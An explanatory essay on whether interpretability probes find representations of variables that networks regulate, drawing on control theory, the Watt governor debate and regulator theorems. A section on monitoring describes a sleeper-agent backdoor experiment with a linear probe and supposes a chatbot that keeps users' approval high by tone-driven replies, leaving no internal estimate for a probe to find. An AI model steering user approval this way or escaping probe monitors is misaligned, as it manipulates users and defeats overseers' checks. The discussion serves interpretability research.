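# Whether interpretability probes detect representations of the variables that learned systems regulate

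## What does it mean for a network to regulate a variable, and to represent it?

A system regulates a variable when its actions hold that variable near a target despite outside influences that push it away. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and the pancreas regulates the glucose in the blood. Artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training, can also learn to regulate variables. For example, a network that steers a simulated car may keep it near the middle of its lane through crosswinds and bends.

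Suppose a researcher records the numbers inside such a network while it drives, and finds a simple formula that recovers the car's distance from the middle of the lane. The network represents this distance if something inside it stands for the distance and the network steers by it. The formula could work even without such a representation. The camera image already contains the distance, and the steering moves the car, which changes the next image, so numbers that depend on the image will tend to follow the distance whatever the network does with them. A system might also hold a quantity steady without storing anything that stands for it, as the governor of a steam engine arguably does. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, therefore has to separate the claim that a network regulates a variable from the claim that it represents that variable.

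### The parts of a feedback loop

In their control engineering textbook, Åström and Murray (2006) use "feedback" to mean that two or more changing systems influence each other, as a room and its thermostat do. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heater on if the room is too cold or off if it is too warm. The heater changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. In a *feedback loop* like this one, a system's actions change what it senses, which in turn changes how it acts.

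The room temperature is the *regulated variable*, which engineers also call the controlled variable. The setting on the dial is the *reference value*, the target for the regulated variable. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that would move the regulated variable if the system did not act. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* give opening doors, changes in the weather and the number of people in the house as examples. An ordinary thermostat works by sensing only the temperature, which all of these disturbances affect.

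Controllers differ in how they turn the error (the gap between the reference value and the measured value) into action. The simplest thermostat uses on-off control, applying full heat when the temperature is below the setting and none when it is above, so the temperature tends to swing around the setting. Proportional control makes the action proportional to the error. This avoids overreacting to small errors but usually leaves the variable somewhat off target, because without an error there is no action. Integral control acts on the sum of the errors over time, so the action can persist after the error has gone. Åström and Murray note that if such a system settles, it settles with no error.

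They also warn that ordinary reasoning about cause and effect goes wrong inside a feedback loop. A heater and the temperature it controls affect each other, so one has to analyse them together. The same difficulty arises when trying to work out what an internal value represents in a network that acts on its surroundings.

### Activations, probes, interventions and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate steps. An *activation* is the state of the network's units at one moment or one layer, in practice a long list of numbers. It varies with the input, whereas the weights usually stay fixed after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations, step by step, into an output.

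A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and records each activation *h* with the variable's true value. The simplest probe for a numerical variable is a weighted sum, *w · h + b*, with *w* and *b* chosen to fit the true values as closely as possible. If the probe also predicts well on new inputs, the variable is *decodable*, whether or not the network uses it.

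An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations, made to see how the network's behaviour changes. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, covers several kinds. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation, patching copies part of the activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and erasure removes the direction that a probe has found. If the simulated car began to wander after such an erasure, that would be evidence that something in the erased direction played a causal role in steering the car.

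A *circuit* is a set of network components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it formally as part of an acyclic graph, with components or features as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. No path through an acyclic graph returns to its starting point, whereas a feedback loop does return, through something outside the network such as the road or the room. A circuit in this formal sense can therefore contain only the part of the loop that runs through the network.

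### The running controller

A controller with a single internal number is enough to make the problem precise. In the *running controller* that number is *u*, and it is also the controller's action. The regulated variable is

*y(t) = u(t) + d(t)*

where *t* counts time steps and *d* is a disturbance that the controller never senses. At each step the controller reads *y* and updates its action by the rule

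*u(t+1) = u(t) − k(y(t) − r)*, with *k* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.

Here *r* is the reference value, and *k*, the gain, sets how strongly the controller corrects. If *y* is above zero, the controller lowers *u* by half the excess, and if *y* is below zero it raises *u* by half the shortfall. This is integral control in discrete steps, since *u* is its starting value minus half the sum of all past readings. The disturbance has a rule of its own:

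*d(t+1) = 0.99 d(t) + w(t)*

where *w* is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The disturbance keeps 99 percent of its value from one step to the next and receives a fresh random kick each time. It drifts slowly and can stay far from zero for a long while.

Let the disturbance start at 4 and the action at 0. The controller reads *y* = 4 and lowers its action by half of *y*, to −2. The disturbance shrinks by 1 percent to 3.96, and a kick of +0.5 brings it to 4.46, so *y* is now 4.46 − 2 = 2.46. The controller again lowers its action by half of *y*, to −3.23. The disturbance shrinks by another 1 percent and receives a kick of −0.8, which brings it to 3.62 and *y* to 0.39. Two more steps, with kicks of +0.3 and +1.0, complete the table.

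| Step *t* | Latest kick | Disturbance *d* | Action *u* | Regulated variable *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 4.46 | −2.00 | 2.46 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 3.62 | −3.23 | 0.39 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 3.88 | −3.42 | 0.46 |
| 4 | +1.0 | 4.84 | −3.65 | 1.19 |

Without the controller, *y* would simply equal *d* and would have stayed around 4. With it, *y* drops close to zero within two steps and then moves mostly with the latest kick, which no controller could have cancelled before reading its effect. Putting the three equations together shows why:

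*y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) − 0.01 d(t) + w(t)*

Any existing error halves at each step, and only a hundredth of the accumulated disturbance gets through. Over a long run, the standard deviation of *y*, a measure of its typical distance from zero, is about 1.15, compared with about 7.1 without regulation.

The memory in *u* lets the running controller fully cancel a constant disturbance. Against a constant disturbance of 4, it would end with *y* at zero and *u* at −4. A controller without memory, which set each action to −0.5 times the latest reading, would settle with *y* at about 2.67, because it would push only while there was an error.

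The controller's rule contains no term for the disturbance, and nothing in it corresponds to the figure 0.99. Yet by step 3 the action is −3.42 while the disturbance is 3.88, so that *u* has become a fair copy of *d* with the sign reversed. Substituting *u + d* for *y* in the controller's rule gives

*−u(t+1) = 0.5 (−u(t)) + 0.5 d(t)*

In other words, −*u* is a running average of the disturbance that gives recent values the most weight. We can describe the controller equally well as gradually reducing its errors or as estimating a hidden disturbance and cancelling it. The arithmetic is identical, so anyone who prefers the second description needs a further reason.

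### Coupling, stored estimates and offline models

Part of the trouble is that "represent" has several meanings. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare its meanings across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and sort them into three levels. In the loosest sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The second level also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or to be in a form the system could use. The third requires that the system actually use the state.

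The running controller's *u* passes the loosest test because it carries a great deal of information about *d*. It also has effects, since it is the action itself. But Baker and colleagues point out that a causal role does not by itself determine what a state represents. The third meaning also requires showing that the system uses the state in the way its supposed content would imply. For *u*, this means asking whether it works as an estimate of the disturbance or merely as an action that happens to match it.

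A network can regulate a variable in broadly three ways. One is *coupling* alone, in which the system and its environment continuously influence each other and no internal state stands in for an outside variable. An on-off thermostat comes close to this. Its switch responds to the current temperature and keeps no record of earlier temperatures. The switch's position still varies with the temperature, so a probe could recover something about the room from it, but the regulation comes from the whole loop of switch, heater and air.

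Another possibility is a *stored estimate*, an internal state that carries information about a variable beyond the current sensor reading and that the system uses as information about that variable. A single camera image shows where the car is in its lane but not how fast it is sliding sideways. A network could compare successive images, keep an updated estimate of the sideways speed, and use it to begin correcting before the car had moved far.

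A network might also contain an *offline model*, an internal process that can keep predicting a variable when the sensors are cut off. The running controller has none. If its sensor failed and the reading stuck at zero, *u* would stay where it was indefinitely. A controller with an offline model of the disturbance would instead shrink its push by 1 percent per step, to about 37 percent of the original after 100 steps, because the disturbance fades at that rate on average. This kind of ability gives the strongest grounds for saying that a network represents a variable. Baker and colleagues allow that the dynamics of agent and environment may explain behaviour that depends only on current sensory input. They find it much harder to explain sensitivity to distant or non-existent things that way, for instance when an animal plans a route it has never taken.

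The boundaries between these possibilities are gradual. Åström and Murray observe that a good thermostat switches the heater off slightly before the room reaches the set temperature, to allow for the lag in the heating, and it is not obvious whether that anticipation amounts to an estimate of anything. A stored estimate that stays accurate for a few steps after the sensors fail is already a weak offline model. The running controller is also a borderline case, because its one number preserves some information about past disturbances that the latest reading lacks.

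The answer can also differ between variables within a single network. The driving network might keep to its lane by coupling, correct for sideways drift with a stored estimate, and use an offline model to track a car hidden behind a lorry. The question "Does this network use representations?" is therefore too coarse, because it doesn't name a variable.

### What a monitor takes for granted

The distinction matters in practice because researchers hope to supervise AI systems by reading their activations. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the goals of interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that apply simple probes to a layer to classify whether it encodes malicious intent. Such monitors might detect something the system's outputs do not reveal.

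There is some evidence that this can work. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to behave harmfully only when the input contains a trigger. A simple linear detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99 percent, where 50 percent would be chance. The detector required a large enough difference in activations, but no account of how the model worked.

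A monitor for a regulated variable depends on the further assumption that there is a state to read. A chatbot that keeps its users' approval high might build up an estimate of how pleased the user is over a conversation and use it to choose its replies, in which case a probe has a definite target. But the chatbot might instead respond only to the tone of each message, softening its replies whenever the tone turns sour, and approval would stay high through the exchange itself. A probe could still recover the tone of the latest message from the activations, but anyone could get the same information by reading the message. There would be no separate internal estimate of approval for the monitor to find, and an operator who was reassured by its absence would be wrong, because the chatbot would still be keeping approval high.

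## Does a Watt governor represent the speed of its engine?

James Watt applied the centrifugal governor to steam engines in the late eighteenth century. It is a useful test case because every part is visible and a single equation describes how its arms move. Philosophers agree about the mechanics, but since 1995 they have argued about whether the governor represents the speed of the engine it controls. Their dispute must therefore be about what representation requires.

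### How the governor works

A steam engine's flywheel tends to speed up when the machinery it drives needs less power, and to slow down when the machinery needs more. Watt wanted it to turn at a steady speed. He linked an upright spindle to the flywheel so that the two turned in proportion, and hinged two arms to the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the arms rise, the valve partly closes, so less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows. When they fall, the valve opens and the flywheel speeds up.

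The engine's speed is the regulated variable, and changes in the load are disturbances. The gearing and the way the linkage connects the arms to the valve determine the reference value, and no part of the governor is dedicated to it.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who started the dispute, describes the arms with an equation. Writing *s* for the speed of the spindle, it is

*θ″ = s² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r θ′*

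where *θ* is the angle between an arm and the spindle, *θ′* is the rate at which the angle changes (its angular velocity), and *θ″* is the rate at which *θ′* changes (its angular acceleration). The other letters are constants: *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of an arm, and *r* measures the friction in the hinges. The first term on the right is the outward push from the spinning. Gravity supplies the second, which pulls the arms down, and friction the third, which damps their motion. The engine's own speed is *s* divided by a fixed gearing ratio.

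If the engine runs at one speed for long enough, the arms stop moving, and *θ′* and *θ″* are both zero. The outward push then balances gravity. As long as the arms have lifted at all, we can divide both terms by sin *θ*, which leaves

*cos θ = g / (l s²)*

With arms 0.3 metres long, *g/l* is 32.7. At a spindle speed of 7 radians per second, a little over one turn a second, cos *θ* is 32.7/49, and the arms settle at about 48 degrees. At 8 radians per second, cos *θ* is 32.7/64, and they settle at about 59 degrees. A scale painted behind the arms could therefore serve as a speedometer, but not below about 5.7 radians per second, where the arms hang straight down whatever the speed.

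The scale would also be wrong while the speed was changing. Suppose the spindle has been turning steadily at 7 when someone disconnects a machine, and the speed reaches 8 before the heavy balls move. The arms are still at 48 degrees, so the scale reads 7 even though the speed is now 8. The arms have begun to accelerate, however, and the equation gives their acceleration as *θ″* = (64 − 49) × 0.745 × 0.667, or about 7.45 radians per second squared.

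Anyone who knew this acceleration could correct the reading. Rearranged, the equation becomes

*s² = (θ″ + r θ′ + (g/l) sin θ) / (sin θ cos θ)*

In the example, the numerator is 7.45 + 0 + 24.36 and the denominator is 0.497, so *s²* is 64 and *s* is 8. As long as the arms are off the vertical, their angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration together determine the speed exactly, whether or not the speed is changing.

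A researcher who recorded only the angle could thus decode the speed with some error, and one who recorded all three quantities could decode it perfectly. Neither result would settle whether anything in the governor stands for the speed, because both sides of that argument accept the equation and so already know what an observer could recover from the arms.

### Van Gelder's arguments and Bechtel's replies

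Van Gelder brought the governor into philosophy in his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, which challenged the view that thinking is computation over internal representations. He compared Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure, work out the necessary valve adjustment, make it and start again. This machine would contain a number for the speed. Watt's governor does the same job without such a number or any calculation, and van Gelder suggested that minds might be more like it than like a computer.

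He relied only on what he considered the core of any reasonable account of representation, a state that "stands in for some further state of affairs" and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards it. In his 1998 reply, *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel accepts this idea and argues that the governor's arms satisfy it. On his account, a representation involves something represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that relies on the state because of that information. In the governor these are the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms and the valve.

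Van Gelder mainly argued that calling the angle of the arms a representation explains nothing, and he observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they don't have to use the word, because an explanation that runs from the flywheel to the arms to the valve already treats the angle as standing in for the speed. He adds that the flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, and that Watt inserted the arms to put the speed into a form that could. This explains why the governor has arms, which the equation does not. But the explanation may not need the notion of standing in. The purpose of the arms would be just as clear if we said that Watt wanted a part that could move a valve and whose position depended on the speed.

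Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between the angle and the speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, which is why his account includes a user. His example is cells in a frog's retina that fire when small blobs move across the frog's view. The correlation led researchers to the cells, but it fits "small moving blob" as well as "bug". They call the cells bug detectors because the frog responds to the firing in ways that suit catching bugs. Neither philosopher would accept a successful probe as proof of representation.

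Van Gelder argues that the angle of the governor's arms does not even properly correlate with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind the engine except at equilibrium, and they adjust the valve while lagging. This objection seems weak, since speedometer needles also lag a little and we still take them to indicate speed. Bechtel replies that a lagging state may partly misrepresent its object, and that any account of representation has to allow for error. He cites Ruth Millikan, who holds that a state can represent something it has never correctly indicated. For example, an instrument built to detect radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if all its alarms were false.

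The argument van Gelder considered deepest is that the ordinary concept of representation is too crude to describe how the engine and the governor's arms influence each other. The engine's speed continuously affects how the arms move, while the arms, through the valve, continuously affect how the speed changes. Bechtel argues that this mutual influence is compatible with representation, because a state can stand in for something by being coupled to it and also help to produce a response that changes what it represents.

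The computational governor supports him. Its stored number depends on the flywheel's speed and, through the valve, changes that speed, so the number is also part of a feedback loop. If being part of a feedback loop ruled out representation, this number would not be a representation, yet van Gelder treated it as a clear case of one. Van Gelder could reply that the computational governor alternates between measuring and acting, whereas Watt's does both at once. But a digital controller might alternate a thousand times a second, and it is hard to see why a faster cycle would stop the number from standing for the speed.

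### Exactness, error and the observer

Bechtel's replies answer van Gelder's objections but don't show that his own account of representation is strict enough. The rearranged equation could be used to strengthen it. Perhaps the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the arms together represent the speed, rather than the angle alone. Together they match the speed perfectly, which provides the correspondence van Gelder found missing. The equation and the representational description also no longer seem to conflict, because the equation now specifies how the arms encode the speed.

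With a rigid linkage, the valve's opening depends on only one of these three quantities, the angle of the arms. Arms at 48 degrees hold the valve at the same opening whether they are still or beginning to accelerate. An observer with instruments could combine all three quantities to get the exact speed, but the angle alone matches the speed only roughly when the speed is changing. A variable can therefore be perfectly decodable from a set of states that the system does not use in that combination.

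Exactness also makes it harder to find a case of misrepresentation, and Bechtel holds that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. The angle alone can easily misrepresent the speed. Just after the speed rises from 7 to 8, the angle still has the value that goes with 7, and the valve is open too far. The equation always holds in a working governor, so the three quantities together could be wrong only if something broke. For example, if a hinge rusted solid with the arms at 48 degrees, the valve would stay at the setting for a speed of 7 even if the engine raced.

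Some critics would deny that the rusted governor has made a mistake. It obeys the laws of mechanics as well as an undamaged one does, and only someone who knows its purpose will see an error. The arms would swing the same way if a hand crank turned the spindle, and the linkage could operate a different machine. On this view, observers attribute representations to the governor because this helps them understand its design, and representation plays no part in how it runs.

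Bechtel can answer by appealing to function. On the accounts he draws on, a part has a function when biological or social selection explains why it is there. Watt chose the arms because their position varies with the speed, and this is true regardless of who observes the engine. The representation is therefore not just an observer's interpretation, although it depends on the machine's history as well as its present state. A critic can accept this and still insist that the mechanics explain everything the governor does, and that the history explains only why it exists. This disagreement is about what we want an explanation for, so more facts about governors seem unlikely to settle it.

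The governor's history may also leave it partly unclear what the arm angle represents. At the same boiler pressure, a heavier load needs more steam, so the valve settles wider open, with the arms lower and the engine turning slightly more slowly. The settled angle therefore carries information about load as well as speed, and a probe trained to predict load would succeed too. Watt meant the governor to control speed, which gives us a reason to say that the angle represents speed. Training shapes a neural network's activations, but there may be no comparable record of what a given activation is for.

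Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, grants that van Gelder is right about the governor but denies that much follows about minds. Van Gelder had compared the governor's role in his theory with that of the Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, in theories of mind as symbol manipulation. But mathematicians have proved the Turing machine equivalent to the other members of a well-defined class. Eliasmith points out that the governor, a single physical device, provides no formal way to tell which other systems are like it in the relevant respects.

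Eliasmith also finds an inconsistency in van Gelder's position. Van Gelder recognised that a theory of cognition without any representations could fail as behaviourism, the school of psychology that disregarded inner states, had failed. He therefore allowed dynamical models to contain unusual kinds of representation, including trajectories and attractors (states towards which a system tends to settle). Eliasmith asks why the governor would not count as representational under such a broad notion. This is a fair challenge, because the governor also has an attractor: under a fixed load, a well-behaved governor settles to a particular speed and arm angle. Van Gelder did not have to accept that every attractor represents something, but he needed a condition that excluded the governor's.

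Eliasmith (2003) gives a more positive account in *Moving Beyond Metaphors*. He models representation on codes such as Morse, which have one procedure for encoding letters and another for decoding them. In a nervous system, encoding turns a stimulus into patterns of firing, and decoding recovers information about the stimulus from those patterns. Neuroscientists often describe only the encoding, and Eliasmith objects that this leaves no way to determine whether the encoding matters to the system. He says a representation must at least be able to stand in for what it represents.

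The governor appears to meet this minimum. Its spinning encodes the engine's speed as an arm angle, and the steady-state formula decodes the speed from that angle. But the observer supplies the formula. The governor never recovers the speed, because its linkage turns the angle directly into a valve opening. If it is enough that someone could decode the variable, every successful probe finds a representation, but if the system itself has to do something equivalent, a probe's accuracy cannot show whether there is one.

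Eliasmith also warns against taking the governor as a model of the brain. The governor is a standard example of classical control theory, which describes a system by its inputs and outputs. From the 1960s, modern control theory added variables for the system's internal state, and he thinks brains are complex enough to need such a description. But a state variable is not necessarily a representation. The angle and angular velocity of the arms are state variables in any full description of the governor, and van Gelder accepted both.

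### Representations need not be symbols

Part of the argument about the governor is about a different question: whether its states are discrete or symbolic. The computational governor has a number for the speed, and it also works on separate symbols in separate steps. Van Gelder held that a device that represents will normally also compute, carry out its operations in sequence, and divide into modules with their own subtasks. If that were right, the fact that Watt's governor adjusts continuously rather than in steps would be evidence that it lacks representations.

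Bechtel splits the package by distinguishing what a state stands in for from the state's format. Psychologists argued for years about whether mental images are formatted like pictures or like sentences, but both sides assumed that the images represented something. The height of the mercury in a thermometer varies continuously and still carries information about temperature. Bechtel quotes van Gelder and Robert Port, who themselves wrote that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation". For them, the important difference was that a dynamical model's rules apply to numerical states, whereas a computational model's rules apply to representations.

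The governor does not fit the package very well either, because it runs continuously but has parts with different functions. Bechtel divides it into three components that work on different principles. Steam pressure and resistance set the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force sets the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage sets the valve.

If a ratchet made the arms move in one-degree clicks, the governor's angle would be discrete, the valve would move in small jumps, and regulation would be a little rougher. None of this would give anyone a reason to change their mind about whether the arms represent the speed. An on-off thermostat is one of the weaker candidates for a stored estimate, even though its switch has only two positions. Similarly, smooth variation in a neural network's activations does not count against representation, and separate clusters do not establish it.

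### What a state must do to count as a representation

Stricter accounts require a representation to have some independence from the thing it represents. Van Gelder took his definition from the philosopher John Haugeland, for whom representations matter because they stand in for things that are absent. The governor does badly on this test. If someone disconnected the spindle from the flywheel while the engine was running, the arms would drop as though the engine had stopped, the valve would open wide and the engine would race. The running controller would at least hold its last action if its reading stuck at zero.

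The lecture slides *Representation II* class the governor as closed-loop (feedback) control. They also describe an alternative in which an emulator inside the controller stands in for the machine being controlled, and its simulated responses guide the action. The controller can also run the emulator offline to plan its behaviour, so the emulator would easily satisfy Haugeland's test.

Requiring absence may exclude too much. On a strict reading, a frog's bug detectors would not represent a bug they respond to, because the bug is in view. Bechtel calls states like these, and the governor's arm angle, low-level representations. He thinks higher-level representations, such as concepts and linguistic symbols, probably build on them. He also suggests that van Gelder and his allies may have been rejecting only the higher-level kind, in which case part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "representation".

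Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994) look at tasks instead of states. As Bechtel reports, they argue that some problems are "representation hungry", such as long-range planning, where an agent must take absent things into account. Governing a steam engine is not such a problem, because the governor can sense the speed the whole time. But this shows only that the task can be done without a representation, since the computational governor performs the same task and has one. Success on a representation-hungry problem is therefore evidence that a system has a representation somewhere, while success on an easier problem leaves open whether it has one. Most regulation is easier in this sense as long as the sensors keep working.

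William Ramsey worries in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that the word "representation" has come to be applied too easily. If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, provided that it in turn causes something useful, then any causal intermediary can be called a representation. In the governor, the position of the linkage depends on the speed and moves the valve, so it qualifies as readily as the arms do. The valve opening also qualifies, because it depends on the speed and controls the steam. Bechtel's emphasis on function would exclude the valve opening, because Watt did not install the valve to carry information about speed. It would not exclude the linkage, and Bechtel is willing to apply the idea widely. He notes, for instance, that biochemists treat ADP, a molecule involved in a cell's energy supply, as carrying information that the cell needs more energy.

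In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding turns the philosophical requirements into criteria that researchers can test on language models. A component represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the rest of the system uses that information, and if the component can misrepresent the property. The governor's arms seem to meet all three criteria. Their angle carries information about speed, the valve depends on that angle, and holding the arms at 48 degrees could make the valve behave as if the speed were 7. Harding's criteria are valuable because they require more than decoding, but anyone who applies them to a network has to accept that something as simple as a governor might meet them too.

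*Representation in Large Language Models* (Cameron Yetman, 2025) sets four conditions: information, exploitability, behaviour and role. The arms meet the information condition above 5.7 radians per second, although the information is imperfect while the speed is changing. (A stricter measure would subtract whatever the sensors currently supply, and the arms are the governor's sensor.) The arms also meet the exploitability condition, because the linkage can pass their angle on to the valve. Their angular velocity and acceleration add information but fall short on this condition, because the linkage cannot use that information in this way. As for behaviour, the angle's effect on the valve explains how the engine keeps its speed, and clamping the arms would stop the regulation.

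The remaining condition, role, requires a state to function as a representation and not only as a link in a causal chain. Whether the governor meets it depends on how the condition is read. Bechtel holds that it is enough for the arms to be there to make the speed available to the valve, in which case they represent it. A stricter reading requires a state to be able to stand in for the speed when the speed is unavailable, which the arms cannot do. Further measurement of the governor would not settle the question, because we already know what the arms do when the speed is available and when it isn't. We usually don't know this about a neural network, but an experimenter can apply the stricter reading by cutting off the input and checking whether the internal state still follows the variable.

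## Must a good regulator contain a model that a probe could find?

Researchers have proved several theorems meant to show that anything that regulates well must contain a model of what it regulates. If such a theorem applied to trained networks, a researcher would know before training a probe that there was something for it to find. But the theorems differ in what they require of the regulator and in what they mean by a model, and in most of them a system can have a "model" that no probe would detect.

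### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best known of these results is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. It involves three variables. *S* is the state of the system, *R* is what the regulator does, and *Z* is the outcome, which *R* and *S* together determine. Regulation counts as successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely a variable spreads over its possible values:

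*H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)*

where *p(z)* is the probability of outcome *z*. It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

Harwood (2024) works through a small example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which we restate as a heating problem. Cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and a regulator that knows the weather can heat, cool or do nothing. The right choice always makes the room comfortable. If the regulator tosses a coin on cold days to decide between heating and doing nothing, the room is comfortable on five days out of six and cold on the sixth, so the entropy of the room's state is 0.65 bits. If it always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero.

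The proof generalises this step. If a regulator sometimes gets one outcome and sometimes another from the same state of the system, it can lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall. The best regulators therefore produce a single outcome for each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, a regulator could choose among them at random, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, each state has exactly one action, so the action is a function of the state, *R = h(S)*, which is all they mean by a model.

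The title claims much more than the theorem proves. The theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other optimal regulators need not be models. The function *h* can also be constant. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest optimal regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. The angle is then a constant function of the hole's position, so it carries no information about where the hole is. Low entropy in the outcome also isn't the same as good regulation, since a thermostat that reliably kept a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit would produce low entropy too.

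Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out a gap that matters more for probes. The proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model. If the regulator instead receives sensor data from which the state can in principle be worked out, the theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulator *behaves as if* it first worked out the state and then chose an action. It might do this, or it might go straight from the data to the action. The theorem does not establish which, and a probe for the state is useful only if there is some way to tell the two designs apart.

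The theorem also applies little to most feedback loops. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error primitive, because a regulator that waits for an error can never remove all the variation. They prefer regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance, as a cow does when it feels cold air on its skin and generates heat before its blood cools. The controller in the worked example senses only the error, and its action isn't a function of the current disturbance. Its action was 0 when the disturbance was 4.00, and −3.42 when the disturbance was 3.88.

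### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's repair gives conditions under which a regulator must keep an internal model. Suppose a building's regulator sees weather data in the morning and can keep only a note of them until the afternoon. It then receives an instruction that sets its task, such as holding a particular temperature or deciding whether to open the roof vents. Wentworth assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions and that its note contains only the information those decisions require. The instructions must also vary enough that, whenever two sets of morning data imply different probabilities for the state of the building, at least one instruction has a different best response in the two cases.

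Under these conditions, mornings that imply the same probabilities require the same response to every instruction, so the shortest notes don't distinguish between them. If the probabilities differ, some instruction requires different responses, so the notes must differ too. The notes therefore correspond one to one with the probabilities that the morning data support. This is a model in a much fuller sense than Conant and Ashby's, and it would count as a stored estimate because the sensors no longer supply the information by the afternoon.

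The theorem depends on every one of its conditions. If the only possible instruction were "heat if necessary", a one-bit note would be enough. If storage were unlimited, the regulator could keep the raw data and work out the probabilities later or not at all. Most regulators with a single fixed reference value are closer to the one-bit case. Trained networks may face some pressure to limit what they store, but rarely strict pressure to store as little as possible. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't specify how the notes are encoded, so a simple probe could miss a model that the theorem guarantees is there.

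### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle. Francis and Wonham proposed it for linear systems in the 1970s, and Wonham and others later generalised it. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual setting. An environment, which nothing else affects, produces disturbances that act on the plant, the engineers' name for the thing under control. A controller tries to keep the plant in a set of target states.

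The general version of the principle that Thobani examines rests on four assumptions. First, the system settles down, so that the environment's state determines the states of the plant and the controller. Second, regulation eventually becomes perfect. Third, the controller receives only an error signal, so the controller runs on its own when the error is zero. Fourth, the sequence of the controller's states determines the environment's initial state. Together, these imply that each state of the environment has its own matching state in the controller, and that the controller moves through its states in step with the environment.

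A disturbance can continue after the error has reached zero. The sensor then gives the controller no new information, but the controller must still cancel the disturbance exactly at every step, so it has to generate the cancelling signal itself.

The running controller does this for a constant disturbance. The environment's rule is *d(t+1) = d(t)*, and when the error is zero the controller's rule reduces to the matching *u(t+1) = u(t)*. The relation *u = −d* pairs each disturbance with its own action. By the principle's standard, the controller's single integrator, the number that accumulates past errors, is an internal model of a constant disturbance. The action it would hold after a sensor failure is also correct for a disturbance that never changes.

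This model fails if the disturbance rises by 1 at every step. The action must then fall by 1 each time, and the controller lowers it by half the error, so the regulated variable settles at 2. A second stored number, *v*, solves the problem. The controller adds a tenth of each reading to *v*, and subtracts the old value of *v* from its action along with half the error. The regulated variable now settles at zero and *v* settles at 1, the rate at which the disturbance rises. A probe could find this rate in *v*, while in the original controller it appears only as a persistent error. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* derives a linear version of the principle in a few lines and treats it as close to trivial. Even so, an engineer can use the principle to work out how much structure a controller needs.

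Perfect regulation is impossible against the running controller's usual drifting disturbance, because of the random kicks. The best possible controller for it follows the rule

*u(t+1) = 0.99 (u(t) − y(t))*

Because *u − y* equals *−d*, the next action cancels the 99 percent of the disturbance that will remain. Only the latest kick reaches *y*, so the typical size of *y* is 1.00, compared with 1.15 for the running controller. The best controller contains the figure 0.99, which gives it the offline model that the running controller lacks, but it regulates only slightly better.

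A probe would barely distinguish the two controllers. If we read *−u* as an estimate of the disturbance, the error is the same size as *y*. The typical error is therefore 1.00 in one controller and 1.15 in the other, while the disturbance is typically about 7.1. Both controllers appear to track the disturbance well, and only their behaviour without the sensor shows that one of them can predict it.

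### Is this notion of a model too permissive?

Thobani's main objection is that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle both apply the word "model" to things that are plainly not models. One example is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground. Each height of the ground gives the spring a different length. If the bumps die away according to a regular rule, the spring's length follows a matching rule, and when the ground is level the spring stops changing. Thobani shows that such a spring can meet all four assumptions of the internal model principle and its definition of a model. But the spring follows the bumps because the ground keeps pushing on it, not because it predicts them, and it would stop following them if it lost contact with the ground.

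A defender could add a requirement that the environment must not affect the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani responds with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and no later wave moves it. The rock's location shows the height of the first wave, and radioactive decay inside the rock shows how much time has passed since then, so together they determine the height of the current wave. With a suitable grouping of its states, the rock satisfies the definition even though the waves no longer affect it.

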